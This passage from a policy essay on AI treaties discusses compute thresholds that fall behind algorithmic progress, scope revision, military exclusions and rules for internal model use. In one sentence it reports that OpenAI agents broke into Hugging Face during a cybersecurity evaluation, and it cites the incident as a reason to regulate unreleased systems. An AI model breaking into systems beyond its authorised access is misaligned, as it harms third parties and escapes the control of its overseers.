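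Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released up to 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve nine times over the six years that Iceland took. A capability that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need about 2 × 10^22 at the end, and a fixed threshold would have stopped covering it long before then. In the invented example, the dangerous model needs 5 per cent of frontier computing power. Even if that requirement halves only once a year, D can build one after a year and E after two. An agreement among A, B and C that had no gaps when they signed it would have two before most parliaments had voted.

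The remedy is to let scope change without ratification. An AI agreement could treat a lower threshold like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, and the European Commission can already revise the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without a new law. Governments may hesitate to give a technical body that power over their most valuable companies. A right to object within, say, sixty days would make this easier to accept, but it would also be an opt-out, and the largest host would be the most likely to use it.

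Companies can make and retreat from commitments faster than states can. The EU's code gained 26 signatures in three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their Seoul frameworks by issuing new documents, with no notice period, whereas a state has to wait a year to leave the Paris Agreement.

### Armies and models that stay inside the company

Exclusions are hardest to remove when they cover actors that every government wants to protect. The AI convention and the nuclear powers' inspection offers both leave out military work. If A moved a fifth of its 60 per cent into military data centres under an agreement with such an exception, coverage could not exceed 88 per cent even if every state joined. Contractors that build frontier models for armies often build them for civilian users too, so the same model might fall inside or outside the rules depending on who was using it.

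A ban on military AI is out of reach for now, but narrower limits may be possible. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, Trump and Xi have extended that principle to all major military operations. The two governments could put the pledge in writing and define "major". Compliance would be very difficult to verify, because an inspector who can count missiles can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

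Internal use is easier to address, and neglecting it looks increasingly careless. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not serving customers. Rules that take effect when a company releases a product would have applied too late. The AI convention excludes research on unreleased systems, except for testing that could interfere with human rights, and that exception may or may not have covered a break-in of this kind.

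California's 2025 act on frontier models, SB 53, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest of them to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies object that reports about unreleased models could expose trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same concern for decades by letting operators cover sensitive equipment. A treaty's duties could begin when a large training run starts, while the company still has time to stop it.
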